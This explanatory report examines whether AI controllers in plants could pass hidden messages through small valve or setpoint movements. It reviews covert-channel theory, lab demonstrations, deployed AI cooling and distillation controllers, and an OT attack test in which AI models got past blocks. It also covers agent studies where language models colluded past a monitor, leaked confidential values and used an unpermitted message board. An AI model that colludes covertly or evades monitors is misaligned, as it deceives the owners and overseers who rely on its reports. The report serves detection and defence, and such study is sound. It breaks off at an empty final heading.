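# Detecting covert signalling by AI controllers through small physical actuations

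## What would covert signalling through actuators be?

Waterworks, chemical plants, large buildings and power grids run mostly on automatic control. Sensors measure levels, pressures and temperatures. A controller, which is a program and now sometimes an AI, uses these readings to operate actuators, which are devices that change a physical process on command, such as valves, pumps and heaters. Engineers call the computers and networks that run this equipment operational technology (OT).

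Covert signalling through actuators would mean using those adjustments to pass a message that the plant's owner has not permitted and would not readily notice. The controller would still hold levels and temperatures where they belong, but some of its small movements would also carry the message to somebody else. Experiments have shown that hidden messages can pass through a physical process. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI controller signalling this way in a plant. The nearest case involves computers. In a test that the AI company OpenAI reported in October 2026, AI agents on isolated machines exchanged information with no network or shared files, according to Pinheiro's *AI Covert Communication Channels* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

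### One control loop, step by step

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how it works. A sensor sends a measurement to the controller, which uses it and a setpoint (the loop's target value) to calculate a command. The actuator then carries out the command.

*Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) uses the example of a water tank in SWaT, a small six-stage water treatment plant in Singapore used for research. A level sensor sits above the water, a motorised valve lets water in and a pump takes it out. The valve in SWaT can only be fully open or fully shut. Suppose instead that it can open partway, as many control valves can, and that the setpoint for the water level is 80 centimetres.

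The sensor sends an ultrasonic pulse down to the water, times the echo and reports 79 centimetres. The controller calculates that the level is one centimetre too low and commands the valve to open a little further. The valve's motor turns, more water comes in and the level rises. The controller then repeats the calculation with the next reading. Depending on the process, a cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

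How fast the level climbs follows from a mass balance:

dh/dt = (Q_in − Q_out) / A

Here h is the height of the water, Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out, and A is the area of the tank's floor. With a floor of two square metres, one extra litre per second raises the water by half a millimetre per second, or three centimetres a minute. So anyone who knows what the valve and the pump are doing can predict the next level. Anyone who watches the level also learns something about the valve, which is why the tank could carry messages.

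Loops can also be nested, with one supplying the setpoint for another. An AI can command the valve directly, or it can choose the 80-centimetre setpoint and leave a simpler program to control the valve. Covert signalling through actuators therefore includes signalling by small changes of setpoint as well as by small movements of a valve.

### Why the valve moves when nothing is wrong

A valve would settle in one position if the pump were perfectly steady and the sensor were perfect. Real valves keep moving because of disturbances and noise. Control Engineering's *Noise and disturbances in process control* explains the difference using a truck on a motorway. A crosswind is a disturbance because it pushes the truck off its line, and the driver steers back to correct a real error. Snow that hides the lane markings is noise because it makes the driver correct an error that does not exist.

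In the tank, both effects fit into two short equations, a simplified form of the model that Ahmed and Zhou use:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + v(k)

y(k) = x(k) + n(k)

The true water level at time step k is x, and u is the change that the controller's command produces. Process noise, v, is random variation in the plant that no command caused. The sensor reports y, which is the true level plus a measurement error n. The controller receives only y, so it responds to n as if the water level had changed.

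Ahmed and Zhou recorded a level sensor over a tank whose level was constant, and its readings scattered around their average in a bell curve. They list several causes, including sloshing, early echoes from the tank walls, and temperature. Sound travels through air at about 331 metres per second at 0°C, and roughly 0.6 metres per second faster for each degree of warming. If the air above the water warms by one degree, a sensor a metre above the surface that doesn't correct for temperature will misread the level by nearly two millimetres. The controller will then adjust the valve even though the level hasn't changed.

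How strongly the controller reacts depends on its tuning. Most industrial loops use PID control, a fixed formula that adds the present error, its running total and its rate of change. The rate-of-change part amplifies noise, because the slope of a noisy signal is even noisier than the signal. A high gain, meaning a large response to a given error, also amplifies noise. The trade magazine Chemical Processing describes a tank loop in which noise in the level measurement was amplified in the signal to the valve. Lowering the gain reduces the valve's movement but also slows the loop's response to real changes.

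*Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* (2022) simulated four standard test processes under PID control for 1,000 seconds each, with a valve that obeyed every command perfectly, and added up the distance the valve travelled. Measurement noise greatly increased that distance. In one loop, a light filter reduced control performance by 2% and valve travel by 70 to 80%, so most of the valve's movement had done very little to hold the setpoint. The figures will differ in real loops, where valves have friction and can stick. But even a healthy plant's commands fluctuate irregularly, and a small deliberate movement would be one among many with innocent causes. Detection theory addresses how small that movement would have to be to escape a good detector.

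### Covert channels and side channels

The worry that a program might communicate through its side effects goes back to mainframes. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, since the program can vary how heavily it loads the machine and another program can observe the machine's performance. Lampson called such paths covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson also pointed out that suitable coding can get a message through reliably however slight the effect is, provided it is not zero, though the rate may be very low. Lampson did not address whether a third party would notice the signal.

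The current US definition, in NIST's *covert channel* glossary entry, adds that the channel breaks the system's security policy and that the parties using it stay within their access rights. The second point is important for plants because a controller is allowed to move its valves, so a tool that looks for breaches of access rules would not detect signals sent by nudging them.

The same physical event can be a covert channel in one place and harmless in another. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, shows that one policy may authorise a flow of information that another forbids. If an AI heating controller signals to an AI ventilation controller through the air temperature, it breaks no rule when the building's owner lets the two share all their data, but it does when the owner has deliberately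 separated them. An owner who has never decided which controllers may inform each other has no clear basis for calling any signal covert.

Gligor's guide also dismissed as an irrelevant threat any channels that only administrators or operators could exploit, using trusted software. It gave two reasons: such people have to be trustworthy anyway, and they have more effective ways to leak information. The second reason also applies to AI controllers. A controller with an open internet connection has little reason to signal through valves, so signalling through actuators matters mainly where the owner has closed or closely monitors the ordinary routes. But the first reason does not apply, because an AI controller cannot be assumed to be trustworthy.

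A side channel is an unintended leak of information, such as through sound or power draw. Lamshöft (2025), in *Information Hiding in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a dissertation on industrial control, notes that writers often confuse side channels with covert channels that run through physical media, and distinguishes the two by intention. A listener in the car park may be able to tell from a pump's hum how fast it is running, even if no program on the site is misbehaving. If a controller varied the pump's speed to send the listener a message, the hum would be a covert channel. Soundproofing would help in both cases, but examining the controller makes sense only in the second.

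Intention is an awkward test of covert signalling by an AI. A more workable test is whether two parties share a rule by which one varies its actions and the other interprets them.

### Sender, receiver and watcher

Research on hidden messages usually involves a sender who hides a signal, a receiver who reads it, and a watcher who tries to tell whether there is one. This model comes from a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in 1984 and that Lamshöft retells, in which two prisoners in separate cells plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a plot. In a plant, the sender would be the controller, and the watcher might be the operators, a monitoring program or an outside auditor. Some watchers only observe, while others also alter what is sent to try to spoil any hidden message.

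Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) gives the minimum requirements for a hidden channel between two programs on one computer. For a plant, these amount to three conditions.

The sender must be free to vary an action, and this freedom is the main difference between an AI controller and an ordinary one. *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* cites a figure of about 95% for the share of process-industry loops that use PID control. A PID controller's readings and tuning together determine its commands, so an engineer can recompute them. An AI that also weighs energy prices, wear and the weather may have a wide range of commands that would serve the plant about equally well, and it is hard to say which one it should have chosen.

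The receiver must be able to observe the effect, but it need not see the valve itself. Kemmerer's method traces indirect paths, where one operation changes a quantity that a second one depends on. The tank has such paths too. The valve changes the level, a downstream program adjusts the pump in response, and the pump's electricity use changes. Someone with access only to the power meter therefore learns a little about the valve. There is no channel to a party that can sense only its own changes.

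Finally, the two need a shared convention for when a message starts and what the variations mean. Simmons's prisoners agreed on theirs before their arrest. Lamshöft reports that programmers of real malware often write the convention into the code. Two copies of one AI model might conceivably share a convention that nobody arranged, because both had the same training.

Removing any one of these closes the channel. Freedom and observation are easier to check, because an engineer can list every quantity that one party can change and another can read, and discard the rest. Working out whether a usable convention exists takes, in Kemmerer's words, "imagination and insight". Kemmerer also warned that the method increases confidence that every channel has been found but does not guarantee it.

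Whether the receiver is inside or outside the plant's network makes a large difference. A receiver inside reads the plant's own data. It could be a second controller running the next stage, or a program with access to the historian, the database in which a plant stores its readings. It can be far from the actuator, since the control centre of a pipeline or a grid may collect readings from distant sites. A receiver outside has no connection to the network and picks up the physical effect directly. Lamshöft lists sound, light, vibration, magnetism, temperature and radio as media that researchers have considered for this. Such channels attract attention because they cross an air gap, the complete separation of one network from all others.

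The watcher may be able to see the same data as an inside receiver. An outside receiver may rely on something the plant never records, such as the noise of a valve's motor, in which case the logs contain the commands but not what the receiver picked up. However, the outside receiver gets a weaker signal, because the effect fades with distance and mixes with other sounds or vibrations.

### Signalling and sabotage

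Most work on industrial control security deals with sabotage, and Ahmed and Zhou recount the standard cases. In 2000 a contractor's disgruntled employee used radio terminals to spill sewage into parks and streets in Maroochy Shire, Australia. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear enrichment programme and replayed sensor data to hide this. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to customers in Ukraine. The attackers sometimes concealed their actions very well, but each attack aimed to cause damage, which leaves physical effects for investigators to find.

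A controller can send a covert signal without trying to cause harm. Lampson drew a similar contrast for software: a program that works badly leaves its customer with wrong results as evidence, while a program that leaks information generally leaves no indication. In the tank example, a controller would have to overflow the tank or run the pump dry to do harm, and high-level and low-level alarms exist to catch those events. A message would only require a difference that the receiver can recognise, and the level could stay within a centimetre of its setpoint throughout. Signalling and sabotage can still overlap, because frequent signalling would do some damage by wearing out valves, and two controllers might exchange signals to coordinate sabotage later.

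The detectors that Ahmed and Zhou survey mostly work on the residual, the difference between what a model of the plant predicts and what the sensors report. An alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a threshold, which designers set according to the rate of false alarms from ordinary noise that they can accept. Ahmed and Zhou also point out that an attacker who has learned the threshold can falsify the sensor readings by just as much as it allows, at every time step, without setting off the alarm. Unlike a saboteur, who needs these small errors to cause harm eventually, a sender does not need them to add up to anything.

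## Has anyone shown hidden messages passing through a physical process?

Since 2014, researchers have passed hidden messages through physical processes, but only in laboratories and simulations. They have used the loads on simulated power lines, the sound of a motorised valve, and the movements of a robot arm and a drone. There is much less evidence on how well a defender could detect such messages. Most of these studies aimed to show that a channel works, and the most useful figures for a defender come from a single drone flying indoors.

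### Controllers on a simulated power grid

Garcia and colleagues (2014), whose work Lamshöft lists among the physical covert channels, asked whether two compromised controllers could coordinate an attack on a power grid with a secured communication network. They connected real programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that run industrial equipment, to a realistic simulation of a grid. The controllers exchanged information through the loads on the power lines. In a real grid, they could have been miles apart, and their messages would not have crossed the communication network.

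The exchange got past intrusion detection sensors because it produced no suspicious network traffic. It would also have escaped physical inspection because the controllers kept the effects within the grid's normal operating limits. That is a fairly easy test to pass, since a load can be well inside its limits and still differ from what a model of the grid predicts. The result is therefore little evidence of how a detector that uses those differences, or residuals, would have performed.

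### The sound of a valve

*Process-Aware Covert Channels Using Physical Instrumentation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), by Krishnamurthy, Khorrami and colleagues, describes a covert channel with a receiver outside the plant's network. Actuators, sensors and mechanical structures give off sound and other emissions as they work, and the researchers used these to send information to the receiver without altering how the process ran. Lamshöft reports that they demonstrated the channel with the noise of a motorised valve.

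The signalling leaves the process unaltered, so it would not trigger a detector that works on residuals. To catch it, a defender would need a microphone near the valve, or a record of the valve's movements detailed enough to show that some of them served no purpose.

### Messages between isolated zones

Nuclear plants must keep the zone that collects data completely isolated from the zones responsible for safety and security. The barrier may be a firewall or a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. However, equipment in both zones can be connected to the same physical process. *The leaky actuator* (Herzberg and Kfir, 2019) showed how a corrupt actuator in one zone could use that process to send information to a sensor in another. The actuator could then malfunction on purpose while the sensor hid the fault.

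In the example Lamshöft describes, a controller keeps the water in a treatment tank between pH 6 and pH 8. The controller does its ordinary job throughout. The message never reaches the firewall or the diode, so neither has failed.

A month later, Herzberg and Kfir (2019), in *The chatty-sensor*, reversed the direction, with a corrupt sensor sending messages to a corrupt actuator. An honest controller between them, which acts when a reading crosses a threshold, passed the messages on by following its program, so an engineer examining that program would find nothing wrong. Herzberg and Kfir tested the channel and found that the two devices could use it to coordinate an attack.

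Both papers call their channels provably covert, which means that under certain assumptions no efficient detector, present or future, could tell the corrupt device from an honest one. *The chatty-sensor* compares its corrupt sensor with honest sensors of similar specification, so its proof may not cover a watcher who has measured that particular sensor and knows its behaviour in more detail than the data sheet gives.

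In both papers, the sender is a single device in the control loop. An AI controller, by contrast, would command many actuators and see most of the readings. Anyone listing possible receivers would still have to trace indirect paths, as Kemmerer's method does, because the message in *The chatty-sensor* travelled along one.

### A robot arm and a drone

The experiments in *Let's Talk Through Physics! Covert Cyber-Physical Data Exfiltration on Air-Gapped Edge Devices* (Chan, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) include a supervising computer that checks a machine by state estimation, which combines a model of the machine with its sensor readings to work out what it is doing. The attacker has full control of at least one actuator and knows the machine well enough to model the supervisor's estimator, including its noise. Unlike Stuxnet, the attacker cannot falsify the readings that the supervisor receives.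 The receiver is a distant camera, whereas the controllers in the 2014 grid study had direct access to the system's own sensors, as Chan and colleagues point out.

The first machine was a robot arm run by a Siemens industrial controller, with coloured markers to help the camera follow it. The camera read the hidden message without error at 5 and 10 bits per second. At 15 bits per second it misread 15.6% of the bits, because the arm vibrated more and the camera captured fewer frames per bit.

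These figures measure the receiver's success. The arm's supervisor might well have been unable to detect the messages, since in one version of the scenario it receives the arm's position only before and after each commanded movement. More frequent readings would help, but Chan and colleagues note that they would defeat one purpose of putting the computing on the device, which is to send less data over the network.

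The second machine was a small drone, which the defender tracked with twelve cameras that located it to within a millimetre. When the drone flew in circles, its position did not reveal the message, which was in another quantity that hardly affected position. Along one axis, the variance of the position error was 0.00123 square metres without a message and 0.00116 with one, and the variance along the other two axes changed just as little.

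Chan and colleagues then let the defender monitor the quantity that carried the message and told it the encoding. While the drone hovered, the defender's accuracy was 100% at the slowest of three sending speeds and 93.75% at the other two. In circular flight, a simple threshold was only 53.1% accurate because the quantity drifted as the drone circled. A method better suited to the known signal was 90.6% accurate.

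It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. Chan and colleagues describe the circular-flight figures as accuracy in detecting the data that the drone sent, which suggests they are the share of bits that the defender identified correctly. If so, 53.1% is barely better than chance. The percentages are also consistent with very small samples. 15 out of 16 is 93.75%, while 29 and 17 out of 32 are 90.6% and 53.1%. With 16 bits at each speed, the gap between 100% and 93.75% would be a single bit. The figures also come without a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how often the same thresholds would have flagged a drone that wasn't sending hidden data.

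Knowing the encoding is a very large advantage. The defender knew where to look and what a signal would look like, so it had only one pattern to test for. A plant's staff would have to consider many quantities and many possible conventions, and each additional test could raise another false alarm. Chan and colleagues give no detection rate for a defender who measures the right quantity without knowing the encoding, which is the case closest to that of the plant's staff.

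They also tried a harder convention that the defender would know only in part. The drone sent eight bits, but a defender with partial knowledge would have read six and recovered the wrong message.

A watcher who misreads a message has still detected it. Lamshöft grades concealment by how much a watcher can discover. The best case for the sender is a watcher who has no idea that a message exists, followed by one who suspects a message but cannot access it, and then one who can find the message but not read it. A well-founded suspicion may be enough for a plant's owner, who can take the controller out of service without reading the message.

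Chan and colleagues are frank that their defender was unrealistically well equipped. Position estimates for a drone outdoors are much noisier, and they think state estimation there may not be reliable enough to expose a sender. They consider several countermeasures:

- Designers can remove or disable actuators that a machine does not need. This works for an indicator light, but a drone has to move.
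- Better state estimation, perhaps combined with machine learning on the sequence of readings, might cope with less familiar encodings. Chan and colleagues leave this to future work.
- Attestation checks that a device is running the software it should be running. Methods existed for industrial controllers, but researchers had not yet extended them to more complex machines such as drones.

They fall back on attestation when state estimation fails. Attestation suits their scenario, in which an attacker has tampered with the device's software. It would help less against an AI controller that signals while running exactly the model its owner approved.

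### Lamshöft's classification and the German nuclear work

Lamshöft sorts hidden channels in industrial systems into three families. Network channels hide a message in ordinary data traffic. Out-of-band channels open a new path through a medium such as sound or light, as the valve did. The remaining family, cyber-physical channels, depends on features that only a system with a physical process has, and Lamshöft divides it again:

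- In a property-based channel, the sender changes something that the plant measures, such as a temperature, or changes only the reported value.
- In a behaviour-based channel, the sender alters what the control system does or when it does it.
- In a cache-based channel, the sender leaves information in a device's memory or in the historian for somebody to collect later.

An AI that signalled through its valves could fit all of these classes at once, because its decisions would change, the water would respond and the historian would keep a record. Lamshöft acknowledges that the classes overlap but sees an advantage in this, because a watcher can have two places to look for a message that fits two classes, such as the network traffic as it passes and the database afterwards. The classification is based on a selection of published work, and Lamshöft expects that new kinds of channel may require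 major revisions.

The difference between changing the water level and changing only the reported level matters more for detection than its place in the scheme suggests. In Lamshöft's own case study on process data, the sender altered the readings but not the physical process. A second, independent sensor could expose such a change if it were large enough. If a controller had actually moved the water, a second sensor would not help, because both sensors would report the same true level.

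Plants' monitoring may not cover these covert channels. Many defenders work from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known methods with a separate edition for industrial control. Lamshöft checked that edition in February 2024 and found that it did not cover covert channels in industrial communications or through physical processes.

Much of the German research has come out of nuclear safety. Lamshöft's dissertation draws partly on two projects, STEALTH Scenarios and SMARTEST2, funded by the federal ministry then responsible for nuclear safety. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Lamshöft summarises it, assigns a plant's digital equipment to security levels and zones, and strictly limits and monitors communication between them. Herzberg and Kfir's actuator would get round these limits because it uses none of the links they apply to.

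The same ministry funded *Synthetic Embedding of Hidden Information in Industrial Control System Network Protocols* (Neubert, Peuker and colleagues, 2024) under Germany's reactor safety research programme. The paper starts from the premise, which it does not test, that current network defences are "quite ineffective" against new attacks that hide messages in network traffic. It addresses the shortage of examples from which a detector could learn. Examples are scarce because every hidden channel needs its own laboratory set-up, and planting messages in the network of a working plant would be unsafe.

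Neubert and colleagues record clean traffic from a laboratory system and add the hidden messages to the recording afterwards. An earlier tool took 0.86 seconds to alter each data packet, while theirs can alter thousands almost instantly. This should make it easier to train detectors for network channels, but it is much less useful for actuators because editing a recording has no effect on the plant. If a valve movement were added to the recording, the recorded water level would not change to match. A detector could learn to spot that mismatch, which a real signal would not produce.

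### Hidden channels as a defence

Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979, is still very widely used but was not designed with security in mind. Replacing it is often impractical because older equipment depends on it. *TAMBUS* (2020) presents a way to add security without disrupting older devices. The sending device hides proof of its identity in its ordinary Modbus messages, along with a check that nobody has altered them.

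The method uses two channels, and its developers tested both on an industrial testbed. One channel changes the transmitted values, with an error of only 1.19×10⁻⁵%, or about one part in eight million. For a water level of 80 centimetres, that is a tenth of a micrometre, far less than the ordinary error of an ultrasonic level sensor. The other channel uses the timing of messages and delivered the security information with over 99.99% accuracy.

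Both of these run through network traffic, so their figures don't apply to valves and water, where friction and sloshing would interfere. But they show that a message can be reliable even when it is far too small to meaningfully affect the process.

In *SCAMPER*, Krishnamurthy, Karri and Khorrami (2025) used a single hidden channel in synchrophasor messages for both attack and defence. These messages carry time-stamped measurements of voltage and current that grid operators collect from distant sites. They tried the channel on two testbeds that connect real devices to a simulated grid. The smaller one has four real automation controllers. The larger one, at the New York Power Authority, models the whole New York State grid and includes 54 measurement units beyond the substation under study.

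On each testbed, the channel carried a short word and, by design, did not disturb the grid's operation. In the defensive trial, Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent a cryptographic check on the measurements through the channel, then fed in false data for three seconds. Every check that overlapped with the false data raised an alarm. The checks came every 3.2 seconds on the smaller testbed and about every 1.1 seconds on the larger one.

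Their evidence that an attacker could use the channel unnoticed is weaker. They compared the spread of the timestamps with and without a hidden message, and concluded that the changes were undetectable because they fell well within the usual variation. But a statistical test on enough messages can find a difference too small to see in a chart. They also tried a version that carries more data, and accept that a monitor could detect it by analysing the right part of each message, although monitors in use at the time did not do so.

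Hidden authentication signals make covert channels harder to find, although they are not covert channels themselves if the owner has approved them. If whoever monitors the system doesn't know about such a signal, a detector may keep raising alarms or learn to treat the signal as normal.

### How far this carries over to a working plant

Most of the evidence comes from three groups, so the studies are less independent than they may appear. Luis Garcia and Saman Zonouz worked on both the 2014 grid experiment and the robot and drone experiments. Krishnamurthy, Khorrami and Karri wrote *SCAMPER* and, with two others, the study of valve sound. Herzberg and Kfir wrote two more of the papers. The groups used different equipment and reached compatible results, which lends the findings some support, but no outside team appears to have repeated any of the experiments in a working plant.

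It is hard to say whether noise in a real plant would favour the watcher or the receiver. It would make hidden messages harder to detect, as Chan and colleagues expect for drones outdoors, but also harder to read. In the circular flights, the drone's drift caused difficulty for both the defender and the camera-based receiver, even though the receiver had the benefit of a recorded flight without a message for comparison.

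The data rates are low. At the arm's best error-free speed of 10 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph would take more than nine days to send. A slow process such as a large water tank would presumably carry far less. Low rates are still a concern, because a sender that can interpret its own data can send its conclusion instead of the photograph. Chan and colleagues give the example of a drone that watches a group of soldiers and sends only their number. Eight bits are enough for any number up to 255, and the arm could have sent them in less than a second. Telling another controller when to act would take even fewer bits.

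The researchers altered the sender in advance, placed the receiver where it could observe the effect, and gave both the same signalling convention. AI controllers would have to arrive at a convention some other way, and none of these experiments tested whether they could. People wrote the signalling code that the senders ran, and no AI decided to signal in any of the experiments.

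## What do AI systems control today, and have any communicated in secret?

AI already runs some cooling systems and at least one chemical process, and AI agents have passed each other information they had been told to keep secret. So far, these have been different kinds of AI. The plant controllers are models trained for a single job, such as choosing an airflow. The agents were large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and they worked with text and files on computers.

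### Cooling in data centres and buildings

Cooling a data centre takes a lot of energy, so owners have good reason to let AI look for savings. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a model that has chosen the setpoint for the supply of cool air at a pilot site since 2021. The fans change speed to meet that setpoint. Separate loops control temperature, which must stay between 18 and 30°C, and relative humidity, which must stay between 13 and 80%.

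The airflow setpoint used to come from a simple formula with a few inputs, such as the servers' load and the temperature of the air reaching them. Meta replaced the formula with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns to favour those that earn the most reward. The model trained in a simulator, because a bad choice in a live data centre could overheat the servers. At the pilot site, the model cut the fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, although most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling.

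In 2016, Google's system began recommending changes that operators made by hand. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose among billions of possibilities, discarding any action in which it had low confidence. The chosen action then had to satisfy two sets of safety limits, one applied by the AI and one by the data centre's control system. Operators could take back control at any time, and Google kept the AI to a narrow operating range even though this reduced the savings.

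It is unclear whether Google still works this way. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a system that makes recommendations for human operators to review and carry out, with more automation planned, but this may be a different system or an older arrangement. Human review would make signalling harder, because operators would disrupt any message in the recommendations if they delayed or rejected some of them.

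Google's AI also ran in the cloud, in constant contact with the data centre, so it had an easier way to send messages than through the cooling equipment. It made a decision every five minutes, or only 288 a day, which would limit both how much a sender could convey and how much data a watcher would have to examine.

Other trials have given AI control of more than a single setpoint. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI closed-loop control of the air-cooling units in a large working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21% without breaking any safety or operating limit.

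Researchers working with the building-management company Trane tested an AI in two commercial buildings. Each of the AI's actions combined about a dozen setpoints and on-off switches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the existing controllers followed the AI's setpoints and took over again whenever it could find no safe action. Controlling a dozen settings would also give a sender far more ways to encode a message than controlling a single setting.

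It is hard to judge how common such systems are. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), data centres increasingly use AI for cooling, but the savings they report are not always comparable. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still "in its early stages". *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

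### Two valves in a chemical plant

The best-documented case of an AI moving actuators directly is at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Much of the public information comes from the AI's supplier, Yokogawa, which published *"A world's first" is now routine* and sponsored Control Global's article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

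The AI controls a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The liquid level in the tower affects the quality of the butadiene, and the column is also meant to run on as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Conventional automation had failed to balance these aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

Engineers trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator built from the plant's data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022 the model set both valves itself for 35 days, and nobody had to take over. It has been in routine use for more than four years and has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

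The model works within rule-based limits. The plant's older alarms and interlocks, which automatically block dangerous operations, remain active, and operators can switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. These measures help protect against accidents but would do little about signalling. The staff told Yokogawa that the model keeps the level within 5% of its target, and small deliberate variations inside that range would presumably not trigger an alarm.

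The staff also said that the model sometimes performs "valve operations that humans would never think of". During the 35-day trial, nervous operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it. Operators at Google were also surprised when the AI used winter weather to produce colder water than usual. There is no sign that any of these actions carried a message, and they seem to have helped make the systems efficient. Unfamiliar behaviour is weak evidence of signalling, because an AI that did only what operators expected would be of little use to them.

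None of these operators runs a power grid, and their accounts don't show how far AI controls grid equipment. The accounts also all concern specialised models. General-purpose models may follow, because official guidance already discusses using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to automate routine work. One example is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*.

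### General models in an attack test

Tests of how attackers might use general AI models provide some evidence that these models can operate unfamiliar industrial equipment. The US contractor Booz Allen built an isolated testbed that imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robot arm. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that leading AI models achieved all eight objectives they were given.

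The models were told the boundaries of the network's sections but received no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. They worked out what equipment was present, broke into the systems that ran it and, in the last test, took control of the arm and moved it. The rules required them to wait for human approval before any physical action. One run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also highlights this result.

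Security measures slowed the models down. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. But the models often found a way around these obstacles. They mostly relied on weaknesses that a skilled engineer could also have exploited, such as default passwords, and the main difference was speed.

Similar uses have appeared outside the laboratory. Pogorelec describes an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, which the security company Dragos reported in May. The attacker used commercial AI to map networks and identify a possible route to water-industry equipment, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, says that attackers are using AI to compromise devices and target industrial controllers.

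These cases, in which people directed an AI against somebody else's equipment, differ from an owner's own controller sending messages. Moving a robot arm once is also much easier than keeping a chemical process steady for months. Still, the Booz Allen test weakens the assumption that a general model needs documentation to learn what its actuators do. One of the models also identified that it could falsify the operators' displays, so a watcher would need records that the suspected controller cannot alter.

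### Agents that passed on secrets

Most research on hidden messages between AI agents has used text. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models hid information in ordinary text because a prompt asked them to, in some cases without being given a code. Those experiments show that the models could do this, but not whether they would do it without being asked.

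Staff of the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through a message board they had no permission to use (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Unlike a controller signalling through a valve, these agents did not have to disguise their messages as ordinary work.

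Dineen and colleagues tested a case closer to the valve, in which two agents had to develop their own signalling convention using only messages that a monitor would approve. In the physical experiments since 2014, researchers gave the sender and receiver a shared convention.

In the simpler experiment, the sender saw one of four private values, which it was told to keep confidential, and chose one of four summaries of the same public report. The receiver read the summary and guessed the value. Both then learned only whether the guess was right. After 24 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents got the value right 95% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Six of the nine combinations of models did better than chance.

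A second experiment simulated the response to a computer break-in. The sender worked for a security provider and wrote its own updates, while the receiver worked for a customer and had to decide which of four connections to block. Only the sender knew which connection was malicious, and it had instructions to keep this confidential. A monitor read each update and tried to block anything that looked like disclosure or a code. After 60 rounds, the Sol pairs blocked the right connection an average of 98.8% of the time across ten games, and the monitor approved every final update.

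In a control test, a Sol receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds read the same updates and was right only 26.2% of the time. When the researchers swapped in an update that the sender had written about a different connection, the receiver that remembered the earlier rounds chose that connection in all 160 decisions tested. That receiver was therefore responding to the wording, which it could interpret only because it had learned what this sender's wording meant. The monitor saw each update without that history.

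Results differed greatly between models. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the sender, the receiver was right 96.2% of the time. With Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, it did no better than chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 established a channel in three games out of ten, and the monitor rejected 90% of Claude Sonnet 5's final updates. The most capable models in this experiment are exceptions to the claim in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) that models lack a consistent and robust ability to collude in secret.

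Nobody told these agents to collude, but their reward encouraged what the sender's instructions prohibited, because the two scored as a team whenever the receiver blocked the malicious connection. An owner could create a similar conflict in a plant by separating two controllers and then training both to reduce the same energy bill.

A convention might be harder to develop through valves. The agents' messages usually arrived exactly as written, and each round ended with a clear success or failure. A valve movement reaches another controller late and mixed with process noise, and an energy bill depends on many other things. However, disturbance may not be enough to prevent a channel from forming. When another agent paraphrased the updates, existing channels were disrupted, but three new pairs whose updates were paraphrased from the start all learned to communicate.

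The monitor's failure is also relevant to plants, because an alarm that compares each reading with a fixed threshold takes no account of what two controllers have learned from their past exchanges. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) is a recent attempt to test for hidden exchanges. But Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up from one session to the next. The survey did not cover the physical security of hardware.

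### Signalling with no intent to deceive

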